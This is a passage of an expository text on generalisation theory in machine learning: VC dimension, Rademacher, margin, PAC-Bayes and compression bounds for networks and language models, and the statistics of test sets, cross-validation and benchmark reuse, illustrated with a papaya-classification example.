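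Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. The network's test error fell as the number of training examples grew from about 4,000 to 65,000. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network got all of these points wrong, although they were as typical as any others. They conjecture that deep networks generally learn a boundary that is simple overall but has tiny distortions around the training examples. These distortions hardly affect new examples, but they rule out uniform convergence.

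In the example, the classifier's error on the mirror sample is far above its true error, which is the harmless direction. The theorem therefore does not rule out a guarantee that only prevents the true error from being much higher than the training error. Nagarajan and Kolter reply that existing proof methods bound the difference in both directions and are hard to adapt to bound only one. Uniform convergence may also still work with explicit regularisation such as weight decay, which their examples leave out.

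In a separate experiment, they showed that a bound based on the norms of the weights, rather than their number, can grow with the training set. They trained networks on MNIST, updating the weights after every image. As the number of training images m increased, the test error fell roughly as 1/m^0.43, but two well-known norm-based bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68. VC bounds are vacuous for these networks, but they do shrink as m increases.

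### The dispute over whether VC theory failed

Zhang and colleagues concluded from their results with random labels that generalisation needs rethinking. Wilson (2025) disagrees in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, because much older methods behave the same way. For example, a polynomial of degree 150, trained with a larger penalty on the coefficients of higher powers of x, fits simple data with a simple curve but can also fit pure noise exactly. Gaussian processes, a standard statistical method, fit partly random CIFAR-10 labels without error and still predict reasonably well.

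Polynomials of degree at most 150, when used to classify numbers, have VC dimension 151 with or without the penalty. The penalty rules out no polynomial but makes training favour simpler ones, which Wilson calls a soft inductive bias. The VC dimension does not account for such biases, so it can also fail to explain why models other than large networks generalise. One-nearest-neighbour classifiers, for example, have infinite VC dimension but have predicted well for decades.

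Wilson agrees with Lee and Cherkassky that existing theory is enough, but disagrees about which theory. He relies on bounds that give each classifier a weight in advance (explained in the next section) and lists the VC dimension among the tools that do not work here. He treats structural risk minimisation as a narrow form of soft bias. The norm-based explanation of double descent fits this description, since it is based on ranking classifiers by norm and preferring the smallest.

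Recent work mostly agrees with Wilson about the VC dimension, but not always about whether the puzzle is solved. Zhang and Louis write that explanations based on uniform convergence are often inadequate, citing the random labels and Nagarajan and Kolter's finding that some bounds do not follow the true error. Qi (2026), in *Conjugate Learning Theory*, still describes the success of networks with far more weights than examples as a paradox for VC bounds. Zhao makes the milder claim that uniform convergence bounds may be valid but numerically loose for models that fit their training data exactly.

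The theorem that a class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite still holds. It concerns the worst-case source of data, which its proof constructs by tossing a coin for each label. Zhang and colleagues labelled photographs in nearly the same way, and the networks failed to generalise, as the theorem implies they must. The theorem does not imply anything about how well the networks generalise on the same photographs with their true labels.

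## Bounds that use the data and the trained classifier

A bound that depends only on the class and the sample size must hold for random labels as well as true ones. Later bounds can be smaller because they use more information, such as the inputs in the sample, the distance from the examples to the decision boundary, or the trained weights. But each is less general than the VC bound, and several apply only to an altered version of the trained network.

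### Rademacher complexity

Fitting random labels can itself serve as a measure of capacity. Take the m papayas in the sample, toss a coin for each label, and find the classifier in the class that agrees best with the coins. With "yes" written as +1 and "no" as −1, the Rademacher complexity of the class on this sample is the average best agreement:

Rad = average over σ of [ max over h in H of (1/m)·Σ σᵢ·h(xᵢ) ]

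Each σᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The quantity in brackets is 1 minus twice the lowest training error on these random labels. Rad is therefore 1 for a class that shatters the sample and 0 for a class with a single classifier.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the class satisfies

true error ≤ training error + (Rad averaged over samples) + √( ln(1/δ)/(2m) )

A learner can also use the value of Rad on the one sample at hand, if the last term becomes 3·√(ln(2/δ)/(2m)). The growth function and the VC dimension d limit Rad on every sample of m ≥ d examples:

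Rad ≤ √( 2·ln Π(m)/m ) ≤ √( 2d·ln(em/d)/m )

Chaining removes the logarithm and gives a constant times √(d/m).

The exact value of Rad can be well below these limits. For the one-sided softness thresholds and 10,000 papayas, it is about 0.016, while the formula with Π(m) gives 0.043. With δ = 0.05, the exact value gives a margin of 2.8 points, compared with 3.9 for the later form of the VC bound. Rad can also be small when d is infinite. At the market with 50 combinations of colour and softness, lookup tables produce at most 2^50 labellings, so with 10,000 papayas Rad is at most 0.083.

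Rad depends on the inputs but not on their true labels, so it is close to 1 for a network that can fit almost any yes/no labels, which makes the bound vacuous.

### Margins and support vector machines

A linear rule can classify an example correctly by a narrow or a wide margin. The support vector machine (SVM), which took its current form in a 1995 paper by Corinna Cortes and Vapnik, finds the boundary with the largest distance γ to the nearest training example. A more general version allows a few examples to be too close to the boundary or on the wrong side of it.

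Requiring a margin limits how many points linear rules can shatter, whatever the number of measurements. Suppose Anna places n points within distance R of the origin, and for every labelling some boundary through the origin has all the points on the correct side, at distance γ or more. Write Boris's labels as yᵢ = ±1, and let w be the vector of length 1 perpendicular to the boundary. Then yᵢ(w·xᵢ) is at least γ for every point, and adding these up gives

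nγ ≤ w·Σ yᵢxᵢ ≤ ‖Σ yᵢxᵢ‖

If Boris tosses a coin for each label, the cross terms in the squared length of Σ yᵢxᵢ cancel on average. The average squared length is then Σ‖xᵢ‖², which is at most nR². For at least one labelling, the length is therefore at most R√n, so nγ ≤ R√n and

n ≤ R²/γ²

With R = 1 and γ = 0.1, Anna can place at most 100 points, even if each point has a million coordinates. Without the margin, she could place a million. This matters for SVMs because they often use a very large or infinite number of features computed from the original measurements.

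### Why a large margin does not mean a low VC dimension

An SVM could return any linear boundary, so with k measurements its class has VC dimension k + 1, whatever the margin after training. *How sure are you that large margin implies low VC dimension?* (Mount, 2015) questions the conclusion, found in many accounts of SVMs, that a large margin means a low VC dimension.

The proof of the VC bound doesn't work for the smaller class of boundaries that are at least γ away from every training example, because that class depends on the sample. The proof requires a list of labellings that stays the same however we deal the papayas into a training pile and a ghost pile. A boundary can be far from every fruit in the training pile and still pass close to fruits in the ghost pile, so the list of boundaries with a large margin changes with the deal.

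Mount traces the gap to Vapnik's 1998 textbook. A theorem there limits the dimension to about 1 + R²/γ², assuming that the learner already has the unlabelled examples to be classified, which Vapnik calls the working sample. A later theorem drops this assumption, and Mount found no proof in the book that the limit holds without it.

A valid bound keeps the class of all linear scores w·x with ‖w‖ ≤ 1, which doesn't depend on the data, and uses a stricter count of training errors. For any γ fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ,

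true error ≤ (share of training examples with yᵢ(w·xᵢ) < γ) + 2R/(γ√m) + √( ln(1/δ)/(2m) )

The middle term comes from the Rademacher complexity of the scores. Their best agreement with coin tosses is ‖Σ σᵢxᵢ‖/m, which by the calculation above is at most R/√m on average. With R = 1, γ = 0.1, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the last two terms add 21 percentage points, regardless of the number of measurements. To choose γ after training, a learner can divide δ among several values of γ, as structural risk minimisation divides it among classes.

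### The fat-shattering dimension

The fat-shattering dimension extends shattering with a margin to any class of functions that return numbers. Anna chooses n points and a threshold rᵢ for each, and then Boris labels each point "high" or "low". The dimension at scale s is the largest n for which Anna can choose points and thresholds such that, however Boris labels the points, some function in the class returns at least rᵢ + s/2 at each "high" point and at most rᵢ − s/2 at each "low" one. For functions that return only 0 or 1, the dimension at scale 1 is the VC dimension.

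Peter Bartlett applied this to sigmoid networks in the late 1990s. He showed that if the weights are small, the fat-shattering dimension can give an error bound that depends on the size of the weights and the number of layers, but not on the number of weights.

If the functions return values between −1 and 1, uniform convergence holds exactly when the fat-shattering dimension is finite at every scale above zero. Theorists have only recently worked out what its value at a single scale s implies. Without information about finer scales, no sample size can in general guarantee that all the averages are accurate to within less than s. The best possible guarantee is therefore an error of at most s + ε, for any ε > 0. *Scale-Sensitive Shattering* (2026) proved this guarantee and reports that a 1997 result guaranteed only an error of at most c·s, with c at least 10.

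Alon, Hanneke and colleagues proved in *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale* (October 2026) that order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples are enough for an error of s + ε, the same as for yes/no classes of VC dimension d. For every s and d, some class needs a sample of this order. Earlier proofs had either a larger error or extra logarithms in the number of examples. The theorem establishes how the sample size grows but not the constant, so it gives no numerical bound for a particular SVM.

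### Weighting classifiers in advance

The bound for finite classes gives every classifier an equal share of the failure probability δ. A learner can instead give each classifier h a share P(h)·δ, where the weights P(h) add up to at most 1 and don't depend on the data. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound then show that with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2m) )

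Each classifier now has its own margin. One way to choose the weights is to fix a code that describes every classifier in bits, where no description is the start of another. The weights 2^(−L), where L is the length of the description, then add up to at most 1, and ln(1/P(h)) equals L·ln 2. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a classifier with a 100-bit description has a margin of 6 points, and one with a 10,000-bit description has a margin of 59 points. The number of parameters in a network doesn't matter if the trained network has a short description. This is a compression bound, and it resembles the guarantee for sample compression schemes, except that the description need not consist of training examples.

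If the weights of a network vary continuously, a continuous prior gives any single setting a probability of zero, so ln(1/P(h)) is infinite. PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, avoid this by bounding the average error of many classifiers. After seeing the data, the learner chooses a probability distribution Q over the class and draws a new classifier from Q for every prediction. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, give this version, which holds for every Q at once with probability at least 1 − δ:

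average true error under Q ≤ average training error under Q + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ))/(2m) )

- P, the prior, is a distribution over the class that the learner fixes before seeing the data. The bound holds for any prior, but a poor choice makes it larger.
- KL(Q‖P), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far Q has moved from P. It is the average under Q of ln(Q(h)/P(h)). It is zero if Q equals P, and it is ln(1/P(h)) if Q always returns h.
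- ln(2√m/δ) accounts for the required confidence and is usually small compared with the divergence.

A distribution Q that spreads widely around the trained weights tends to have a smaller divergence from P than a narrow one. The bound is therefore low if the trained weights can change without raising the training error much. Langford's *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (2005) recommended PAC-Bayes and sample compression bounds because they had given practical results for SVMs and neural networks.

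### The first useful numbers for large networks

In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) obtained PAC-Bayes error bounds below 50% for networks with many more weights than training examples. They trained ReLU networks on 55,000 MNIST images to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. They then replaced each trained weight with a normal distribution centred on it, and adjusted the centres and widths of these distributions by gradient descent to minimise the bound. They centred the prior on the random starting weights.

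| | One layer of 600 units | Two layers of 1,200 units | One layer of 600 units, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 471,000 | 2,384,000 | 472,000 |
| Test error, trained network | 1.8% | 1.5% | 50.8% |
| Test error, randomised network | 3.4% | 3.5% | 50.3% |
| KL(Q‖P) | 5,144 | 8,558 | 201,131 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 16.1% | 22.3% | vacuous |
| Upper limit on VC dimension | 26 million | 187 million | 26 million |

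The formula above gives a bound of about 24% for the smallest divergence in the table. Dziugaite and Roy got 16.1% by using a version that is tighter when error rates are low.

Unlike a VC bound, this bound differs between networks trained on true labels and on random ones. To fit random labels, the weights had to move much further from the prior, and the divergence was about 40 times as large. But the 16.1% limits the average error of a network that redraws its weights for every image, not the error of the trained network. It is also about five times the limit of roughly 3% obtained from held-out images. Dziugaite and Roy also tried Rademacher bounds based on the size of the weights, which were vacuous for the networks they trained.

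### Language models

Compression bounds for language models must also deal with dependence between the tokens in a document and with the usual loss having no upper limit. This loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, so it is infinite if that probability is zero.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, counted whole documents as the examples and mixed the model's predictions with random guessing, which caps the loss. To get a short description, they trained a much shorter list of numbers instead of training GPT-2's weights directly. A fixed random projection turns this list into changes to the starting weights, so only the list has to be in the description. The table shows the results in bits per token for the version with 124 million weights.

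| | Compressed model | Ordinary model | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed limit on the loss | 12.1 | 70.8 | 15.6 |
| Loss on validation text | 10.5 | 4.4 | 15.6 |
| Guaranteed limit on next-token errors | 96.4% | 100% | 99.99% |

The bound shows that the compressed model learned something that carries over to new documents. But this model often wrote ungrammatical text, and the bound for the ordinary model was vacuous. The bounds barely changed with model size, and a version with 849 million weights had a bound of 12.0 bits.

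To cover models that people use, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counted tokens instead of documents as data points. Their proof allows each token to depend on the ones before it. With 1.2 trillion tokens, mild compression is enough for non-vacuous bounds, which they obtained for versions of LLaMA2 with up to 70 billion weights, stored at 2 to 4 bits each. For 70 billion 2-bit weights, the square root in the compression bound is about 0.2. If a tenth of each prediction is random guessing, the loss can vary by about 18 bits, so the margin is about 3.6 bits per token, compared with a loss of 15 bits per token for guessing alone.

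This bound instead limits the average loss when every context (the text before each token) is kept from the data and only the next token is drawn again. It guarantees nothing for contexts outside the data. Lotfi and colleagues argue that this loss is still informative because many different tokens can follow most contexts. Across GPT-2 models of different sizes, their estimate of this loss correlated strongly with accuracy on other tasks.

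Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened the token-level bound for models that train on about 20 tokens per weight, roughly the best ratio for a fixed computing budget. Let C be the length of the description divided by the number of tokens, measured in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits). Apart from a small confidence term, the loss of the compressed model is at most

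training loss + C·ln V + Σ·√C + √(2C) + quantisation gap

- V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, so ln V is the loss of random guessing.
- Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token.
- √(2C) is the cost of mixing in random guesses.
- The quantisation gap is the increase in training loss from storing the weights with fewer bits.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 and 3 bits per weight, C is about 1/9, and Finzi and colleagues estimate that the terms after the training loss add about 1.8 nats. A typical training loss is about 2 nats, and random guessing gives a loss of about 11 nats. The variation and the quantisation gap shrink as models grow, so the bound gets tighter. The bound applies to the quantised model with smoothed predictions, and again only for the contexts in the training data.

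### Shorter descriptions

A description that stores every weight grows in proportion to the number of weights, however little the model has learned. In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) base the description on the training process instead. A teacher model trains on real text, and a student trains only on text it generates itself. At each step, a selection rule picks one of the student's candidate batches so that the chosen batches follow the teacher's distribution. Anyone with the student's starting weights and random seed can regenerate the candidates, so the description only has to record which ones the rule picked. The closer the student already is to the teacher, the fewer bits this takes.

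The descriptions took about 1 bit per weight for models trained on 20 tokens per weight, and less for larger models. At exactly 1 bit, the example with a vocabulary of 50,000 gives a margin of about 0.7 nats instead of 1.8. For models with billions of weights, the resulting bounds are tighter than 4-bit storage would give, even if it caused no loss of accuracy. The guarantee covers only the student, whose loss is somewhat higher than the teacher's.

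*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends compression bounds to reinforcement learning that starts from an existing language model, where the description needs to contain only the change in the weights.

### Bounds for the original network

Bazinet and colleagues transfer a guarantee from a simpler surrogate model to the unmodified network. Whenever the network is wrong, either the surrogate is also wrong or the two disagree, so

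true error of the network ≤ true error of the surrogate + probability that they disagree

A compression or PAC-Bayes bound limits the surrogate's error, and unlabelled examples outside the training set are enough to estimate the disagreement. The limits in the table hold with about 99% confidence.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Test error of the network | 0.5% | 5.8% |
| Limit, compressed surrogate | 3.5% | 35.1% |
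| Limit, PAC-Bayes surrogate | 4.8% | 28.1% |
| Limit, surrogate trained on a random subset | 1.8% | 17.4% |

The last row has the lowest limits and uses no complexity measure. For that row, Bazinet and colleagues trained that surrogate on a random part of the data and tested it on the rest. The compression result for CIFAR-10 also relies partly on held-out data. They first trained the surrogate on half of the training photographs. The bound measures the later training on the other half, which hardly improved the surrogate. Most of that guarantee therefore comes from testing an already trained network on new photographs.

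Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, bound the gap of each trained network directly, without randomising or compressing it. Their starting point is the prior probability of a small neighbourhood around the trained network f, which can be above zero even if the probability of f itself is zero. For a loss between 0 and 1, the gap is at most a constant times

min over ε of [ ε + √( ln(1/P(neighbourhood of f with radius ε))/m ) ]

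plus a confidence term. A larger neighbourhood has a higher prior probability but describes f less precisely.

For fully connected networks, Li and Xu derive a bound that, up to constants and logarithms, has the form

test loss − training loss ≲ √( (1/m)·Σ over layers of (width in + width out)·(effective dimension) )

The effective dimension of a layer is roughly the number of directions in which its inputs vary noticeably across the training examples. If a layer has a million weights connecting 1,000 units to another 1,000, but the outputs of the first 1,000 vary in only ten directions, the layer contributes 20,000 to the sum. In Li and Xu's experiments, the complexity measure behind the bound fell as the networks grew, and most layers of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 had an effective dimension near zero.

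This result cannot yet certify that a network will generalise. With three such layers and 50,000 examples, the square root is about 1.1 before any constants are included. The version that Li and Xu prove without further conditions also depends on how the network behaves on the unknown source, so nobody can compute it from the training data. A second version uses only the training examples, but it requires their features to lie in nearly the same directions as the features of new examples. Li and Xu leave open how to verify this condition.

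A bound that uses the trained weights also can't explain why training finds weights with a low effective dimension or a short description. Proofs about gradient descent need stronger assumptions. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the error of deep ReLU networks can fall at the best possible rate as m grows. The theorem covers regression with networks so wide that training behaves almost like a linear method, and it requires assumptions about the smoothness of the function to be learned. It doesn't give a numerical limit on the error of any particular network.

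## Judging a fitted classifier: what the VC dimension cannot tell you, and what to use

Bounds based on the trained weights at least give different values for different trained networks, whereas the VC dimension is a property of the whole hypothesis class and so is the same for every classifier in it. Suppose a straight line on the chart of colour and softness gets 8% of papayas wrong. If the newcomer swaps the labels on the line's two sides, the new classifier gets 92% wrong. Both classifiers come from the class of straight lines, which has VC dimension 3, so the VC dimension gives no reason to prefer either.

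We can also treat a fitted classifier as a class with a single member. Its dimension is then 0, because one function gives each papaya only one label and so can't shatter even one point. This is true of the good line, the reversed line and a trained network with a billion weights, so we can't use the dimension to judge between them.

Common wording makes it easy to confuse a classifier with its class. People write that "a linear classifier in the plane has VC dimension 3" when they mean the class of all such classifiers, and Williams's slides are titled *VC-dimension for Characterizing Classifiers*. The word "model" can also mean either the class or the function that training returned. One check is to ask whether the number would change if training had ended with different weights. The VC dimension would stay the same, because it describes the class.

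### One classifier judged both ways

Suppose the newcomer records 20 measurements for each papaya and fits a linear classifier to 2,000 training examples, with a training error of 8%. The class has d = 21. With δ = 0.05, the later form of the VC bound gives a margin of

√( (21·(ln(4,000/21) + 1) + ln 80) / 2,000 ) = 0.26

so the true error is at most 34%, with 95% confidence.

The newcomer then tastes 1,000 more papayas, and the fitted classifier gets 90 of them wrong.

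| Method | Estimate of the true error | 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| VC bound, 2,000 training examples | none | at most 34% |
| Hoeffding's inequality, 1,000 held-out examples | 9% | 4.7% to 13.3% |
| Exact binomial, the same 1,000 examples | 9% | 7.3% to 10.9% |

These results are compatible because the VC margin holds for every linear rule on the 20 measurements at once, while the test concerns only one rule. Adding the 1,000 papayas to the training set instead of testing on them would have lowered the VC margin only from 26 to 22 points. Lowering it to 2 points would take about 640,000 training examples.

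For the 1,000 test papayas, the fitted classifier is a class of one, with dimension 0. This is not true for the training papayas, so putting d = 0 into the VC bound for the training data gives a limit of 12.7% that is not guaranteed to hold.

### Five misuses of the bound

The first is to read an upper limit as an estimate. *Using the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) Dimension for prediction error estimation* presents the theory as a way to approximate the true error, although its formulas are upper limits. The relative deviation bound used there gives 42% for the newcomer's classifier. Kearns and Ron (1997), in *Algorithmic Stability and Sanity-Check Bounds for Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation*, use a version of the VC bound with a larger constant, which gives 60%, and the 1971 constants give 82%. All these limits are valid for the same classifier and the same data, so at most one could be close to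 the true error, and the test shows that none is.

Ranking two methods by their upper limits is also a mistake. If one method's true error is at most 34% and the other's is at most 42%, either could have the lower true error. Structural risk minimisation does choose the lowest limit, but this gives the best guarantee, not necessarily the lowest true error.

*Press Start to Charge* (Ghahtarani, Cousineau and colleagues, 2026), a paper on charging electric vehicles at home, shows how easily one can assume that a better bound means a better classifier. Its networks are trained to schedule charging so that the load on the grid stays even. Some take the current schedule as input in the form of an image, and others as a list of numbers. Some output one of 96 starting times directly, and others move a block left, right or down, as in Tetris.

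Ghahtarani and colleagues prove that as the number of time slots T grows, their upper bound on the VC dimension grows like log T for the image networks and like T·log T for the list networks. They also show that choosing among three moves gives a smaller error bound than choosing among 96 starting times, under a condition that their game meets. They mostly describe these results correctly as comparisons of bounds, but at one point they conclude that the version with moves "generalizes strictly better", which does not follow from a smaller bound.

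A lower limit also supports the comparison of images and lists. A fully connected network that takes T numbers as input can act as a linear rule on them, so its VC dimension is at least about T. For large enough T, the list networks therefore have the larger dimension. But this affects only the worst-case guarantee, and neither kind of network has a useful one at the sizes in the paper. With the paper's approximation for the dimension, its 200 demonstrations and a list network of the size it describes (about 121,000 weights), the margin for choosing a starting time is about 260, where a margin of 1 is already 100 percentage points. For the version with moves, the margin is at least 25.

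The paper's practical conclusion has better support. Ghahtarani and colleagues ran all four combinations on the same 100 simulated days and reported 95% confidence intervals, and the image network with moves did best overall. The tests measured how even the load was, not the generalisation gap, so they can't validate the theory's comparison of bounds on that gap, although the researchers write that they do.

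A third misuse is to compare dimensions and ignore training error. Suppose the newcomer also fits a straight line using only colour and softness, and the line's training error is 30%. With d = 3 and 2,000 examples, the margin is 12 points, less than half the margin for 20 measurements. But the limit is 42%, compared with 34% for 20 measurements. A low dimension makes it likely that the training error is close to the true error, even if both are high.

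The bound also fails if the learner chooses the class after looking at the data. Suppose the newcomer starts with 1,000 measurements, keeps the 20 that best match the labels, and then uses d = 21. The method could have kept any of about 3 × 10^41 sets of 20 measurements. Dividing δ among these sets raises the margin from 26 to 34 points, and the limit from 34% to 42%. Choosing the 20 measurements from an earlier, separate sample would avoid this increase.

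Finally, a fitted classifier can generalise well even when its VC dimension is infinite, as nearest-neighbour classifiers show. You can estimate their true error on a test set as easily as you can for a linear classifier.

### How precise a test is

If a classifier has true error p, the number of errors it makes on m independent test examples follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in m tosses of a biased coin. The exact upper limit on the true error is the largest p for which the chance of seeing no more errors than we observed is at least δ. For a two-sided 95% interval, we use δ = 2.5% on each side.

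Langford gives the example of a classifier that makes 38 errors on 100 examples. At 90% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives a range of 26% to 50% for the true error rate, and the exact calculation gives 30% to 47%. The exact calculation's advantage grows as the error rate falls, because low error rates vary less from sample to sample. If a classifier makes no errors on m examples, its true error rate is at most ln(1/δ)/m with confidence 1 − δ, which is 0.3% for 1,000 examples at 95% confidence.

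Many people instead use the observed error rate plus or minus two standard errors, treating the rate as normally distributed. Langford compared this with the exact method on decision trees for a range of standard data sets. Some of the approximate intervals extended below 0 or above 1, and a tree with no test errors got an interval of zero width.

Comparing two classifiers tested on the same examples requires a different calculation, based on the examples that only one of them gets wrong. Suppose a second classifier gets 70 of the same 1,000 papayas wrong. Its exact interval is 5.5% to 8.8%, which overlaps the first one's. But suppose also that the first classifier alone gets 25 papayas wrong and the second alone gets 5 wrong. If they were equally good, the probability of those 30 papayas splitting at least as unevenly as 25 to 5 would be about 0.03%. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set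 Overuse* (2019) notes that such paired comparisons can give tighter bounds than separate intervals.

Holding out a test set leaves fewer examples for training, which can make the classifier worse. Langford points out that for some combinations of algorithm and problem, training on the held-out examples as well would reduce the true error from 50% to zero.

### Cross-validation

Cross-validation uses every example for both training and testing, but never for both at once. With 3,000 papayas in ten groups of 300, the newcomer trains on nine groups, tests on the tenth, and repeats this until each group has been the test group once. The estimated error rate is the average of the ten test results. Any step that uses the labels, such as choosing 20 measurements out of 1,000, has to be part of the training and be repeated from scratch in each round, because otherwise the test papayas influence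 the classifier.

The newcomer trains the final classifier on all 3,000 papayas, so it is not one of the ten classifiers. *Cross-validation* (2021) proves that in linear regression the cross-validation estimate is closer to the average error of models trained on many different data sets than to the error of the final model. Cross-validation is therefore more useful for judging the training method than for judging the particular classifier that the method returned.

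The ten results also depend on one another, because any two training sets share most of their papayas. Treating the 3,000 individual results as independent therefore makes the interval too narrow. *Cross-validation* reports that, in difficult cases, such intervals miss the true value two to three times as often as they should, and recommends a nested version that repeats cross-validation inside each training set. *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error* (2020) gives intervals that become exact as the sample grows, provided the training method meets a stability condition.

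Stability matters most in leave-one-out cross-validation, where each group contains a single example. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each papaya is tasty, and a method gives every new fruit the more common label in its training set. Its true error is 50%. Now take a sample with 500 tasty papayas and 500 bad ones. Leaving out any papaya makes the opposite label more common, so the method gets every papaya wrong and the estimated error is 100%. The chance of such an even split is about 2.5%.

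Kearns and Ron review a theorem by Luc Devroye and Terry Wagner that limits the error of the leave-one-out estimate when leaving out one example rarely changes many of the classifier's answers. Nearest-neighbour methods have this property, because one papaya affects only the answers for the fruits most similar to it. For several such methods, the leave-one-out estimate therefore gets closer to the true error as m grows, even though their VC dimension is unlimited.

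The theorem's guarantee is still weak at high confidence. With 2,000 examples and 95% confidence, it allows the error estimate to be off by 7 percentage points, even if leaving out an example never changes the classifier. Hoeffding's inequality gives 3 points for a fixed classifier with the same number of examples and the same confidence.

Many methods are less stable than nearest neighbours. When a single example changes, ERM may switch between two very different classifiers with almost equal errors. Kearns and Ron prove that even then, leave-one-out can't be a much less accurate estimate of the true error than the training error is, as long as the true error of the returned classifier changes little. For ERM in general, their worst-case guarantee has to depend on the VC dimension.

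### Testing many classifiers on the same examples

With 10,000 test examples, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 1.4 points for one classifier. If someone tests 1,000 classifiers and wants the margin to hold for all of them, the union bound raises it to 2.3 points. The increase is small, but all 1,000 classifiers must be fixed before anyone sees a test result.

*Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) contrasts this with the usual practice, in which researchers design each new model after seeing how earlier ones did, so each published model passes some information about the test set on to later ones. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) stresses that this happens even if the test examples stay secret, because the scores alone reveal information about them.

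A simple attack shows how much this can matter. A developer submits 1,000 classifiers that label papayas by coin toss. Whenever one gets more than half of the 10,000 test papayas wrong, the developer reverses all its answers. The average test error is then about 49.6%, close to the true error of 50%. But a majority vote of the 1,000 classifiers has a test error of about 40%, while its true error is still 50%. The margin of 2.3 points doesn't apply to the vote, because the developer used the earlier test results to build the vote.

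As with training, we have to count every classifier the method could have returned. The developer reverses or keeps each of the 1,000 classifiers, so there are 2^1000 possible votes, and the union bound gives a margin of 19 points. We can reduce the number of possible classifiers by revealing less to the developer. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a leaderboard called the Ladder, which updates its published score only when a submission clearly beats the best one so far. The developer then learns little from most submissions, and the required test set grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions.

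### What happens to reused test sets in practice

Ordinary research seems to cause much less overfitting to the test set than the attack does. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) notes that researchers had reported hundreds of results on the same 50,000 ImageNet test images. When Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test sets by the original procedures, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. But models that did better on the old test sets generally also did better on the new ones. Accuracy fell by a similar amount for models older than ImageNet, which could not have adapted to its test set. A small change in the kind of images is therefore a more likely cause of the drop than overuse of the test set.

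Competitions on the website Kaggle give a more direct comparison, because contestants see their scores on one test set throughout, and a second set, used only once, decides the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared results on the two sets in more than 100 competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) deliberately broke the rule against tuning on test data. They trained 36,000 networks on five benchmarks, using eight architectures for each. In every run, they tried 30 random settings, such as learning rates, and compared the setting that did best on a validation set with the one that did best on the test set. Choosing on the test set raised test accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by up to 2.8 points on a small language task.

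When Fregonara and colleagues tuned every architecture on the test set, the ranking stayed the same on three benchmarks, and two adjacent architectures swapped places on each of the other two. But when only one architecture was tuned this way, it often overtook a rival. The experiment also chose settings at random, so it did not test what happens when choices build on earlier results, as they must for the coin-toss attack to work.

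Reuse may do so little harm for several reasons. Similar models make similar errors, so testing another one adds less risk than the union bound assumes. Having more categories also makes overfitting harder. Blum and Hardt propose that researchers mostly react to clear improvements over the best earlier result, and so behave as if they were using the Ladder.

Allouah and Duchi show that this last protection can fail when a benchmark scores submissions on several criteria, because many more submissions can then be the best at something. The required test set size still grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions k when the number of criteria is fixed, but it grows like √k once the number of criteria is of order log k.

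They also attacked four language model benchmarks with systems that sent each question to one of two existing models at random, and then combined these systems by majority vote. With feedback on several tasks, the attacker won on the reused questions but not on new ones in 95% of trials on average. That figure was 49% when the attacker could see only a new best overall score. The attacks, which used 2,048 to 32,768 submissions, prove that the weakness exists, but not that ordinary developers run into it.

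*Generalization in Classification* recommends keeping several test sets and, after each round of results, using the old test set for validation. For a single important decision, the safest choice is a test set that nobody has used before.

### Error bars for AI evaluations

Scores for language models are often published without error bars. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating evaluations as experiments and reporting how precise the results are. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that error bars based on the normal distribution are usually far too small for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. A model that answers 30 out of 30 questions correctly could have a true error rate of up to 9.5%, by an exact binomial calculation at 95% confidence.

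Test examples can also come in groups. Suppose the 1,000 test papayas come from 100 trees, ten from each, and the classifier's errors on papayas from the same tree have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of the test error is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as large as it would be with independent papayas, so the 1,000 papayas give about as precise an estimate as 270 independent ones. The margin of error rises from about 1.8 to 3.4 percentage points. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) covers how to plan language model evaluations in which several problems come from one source.

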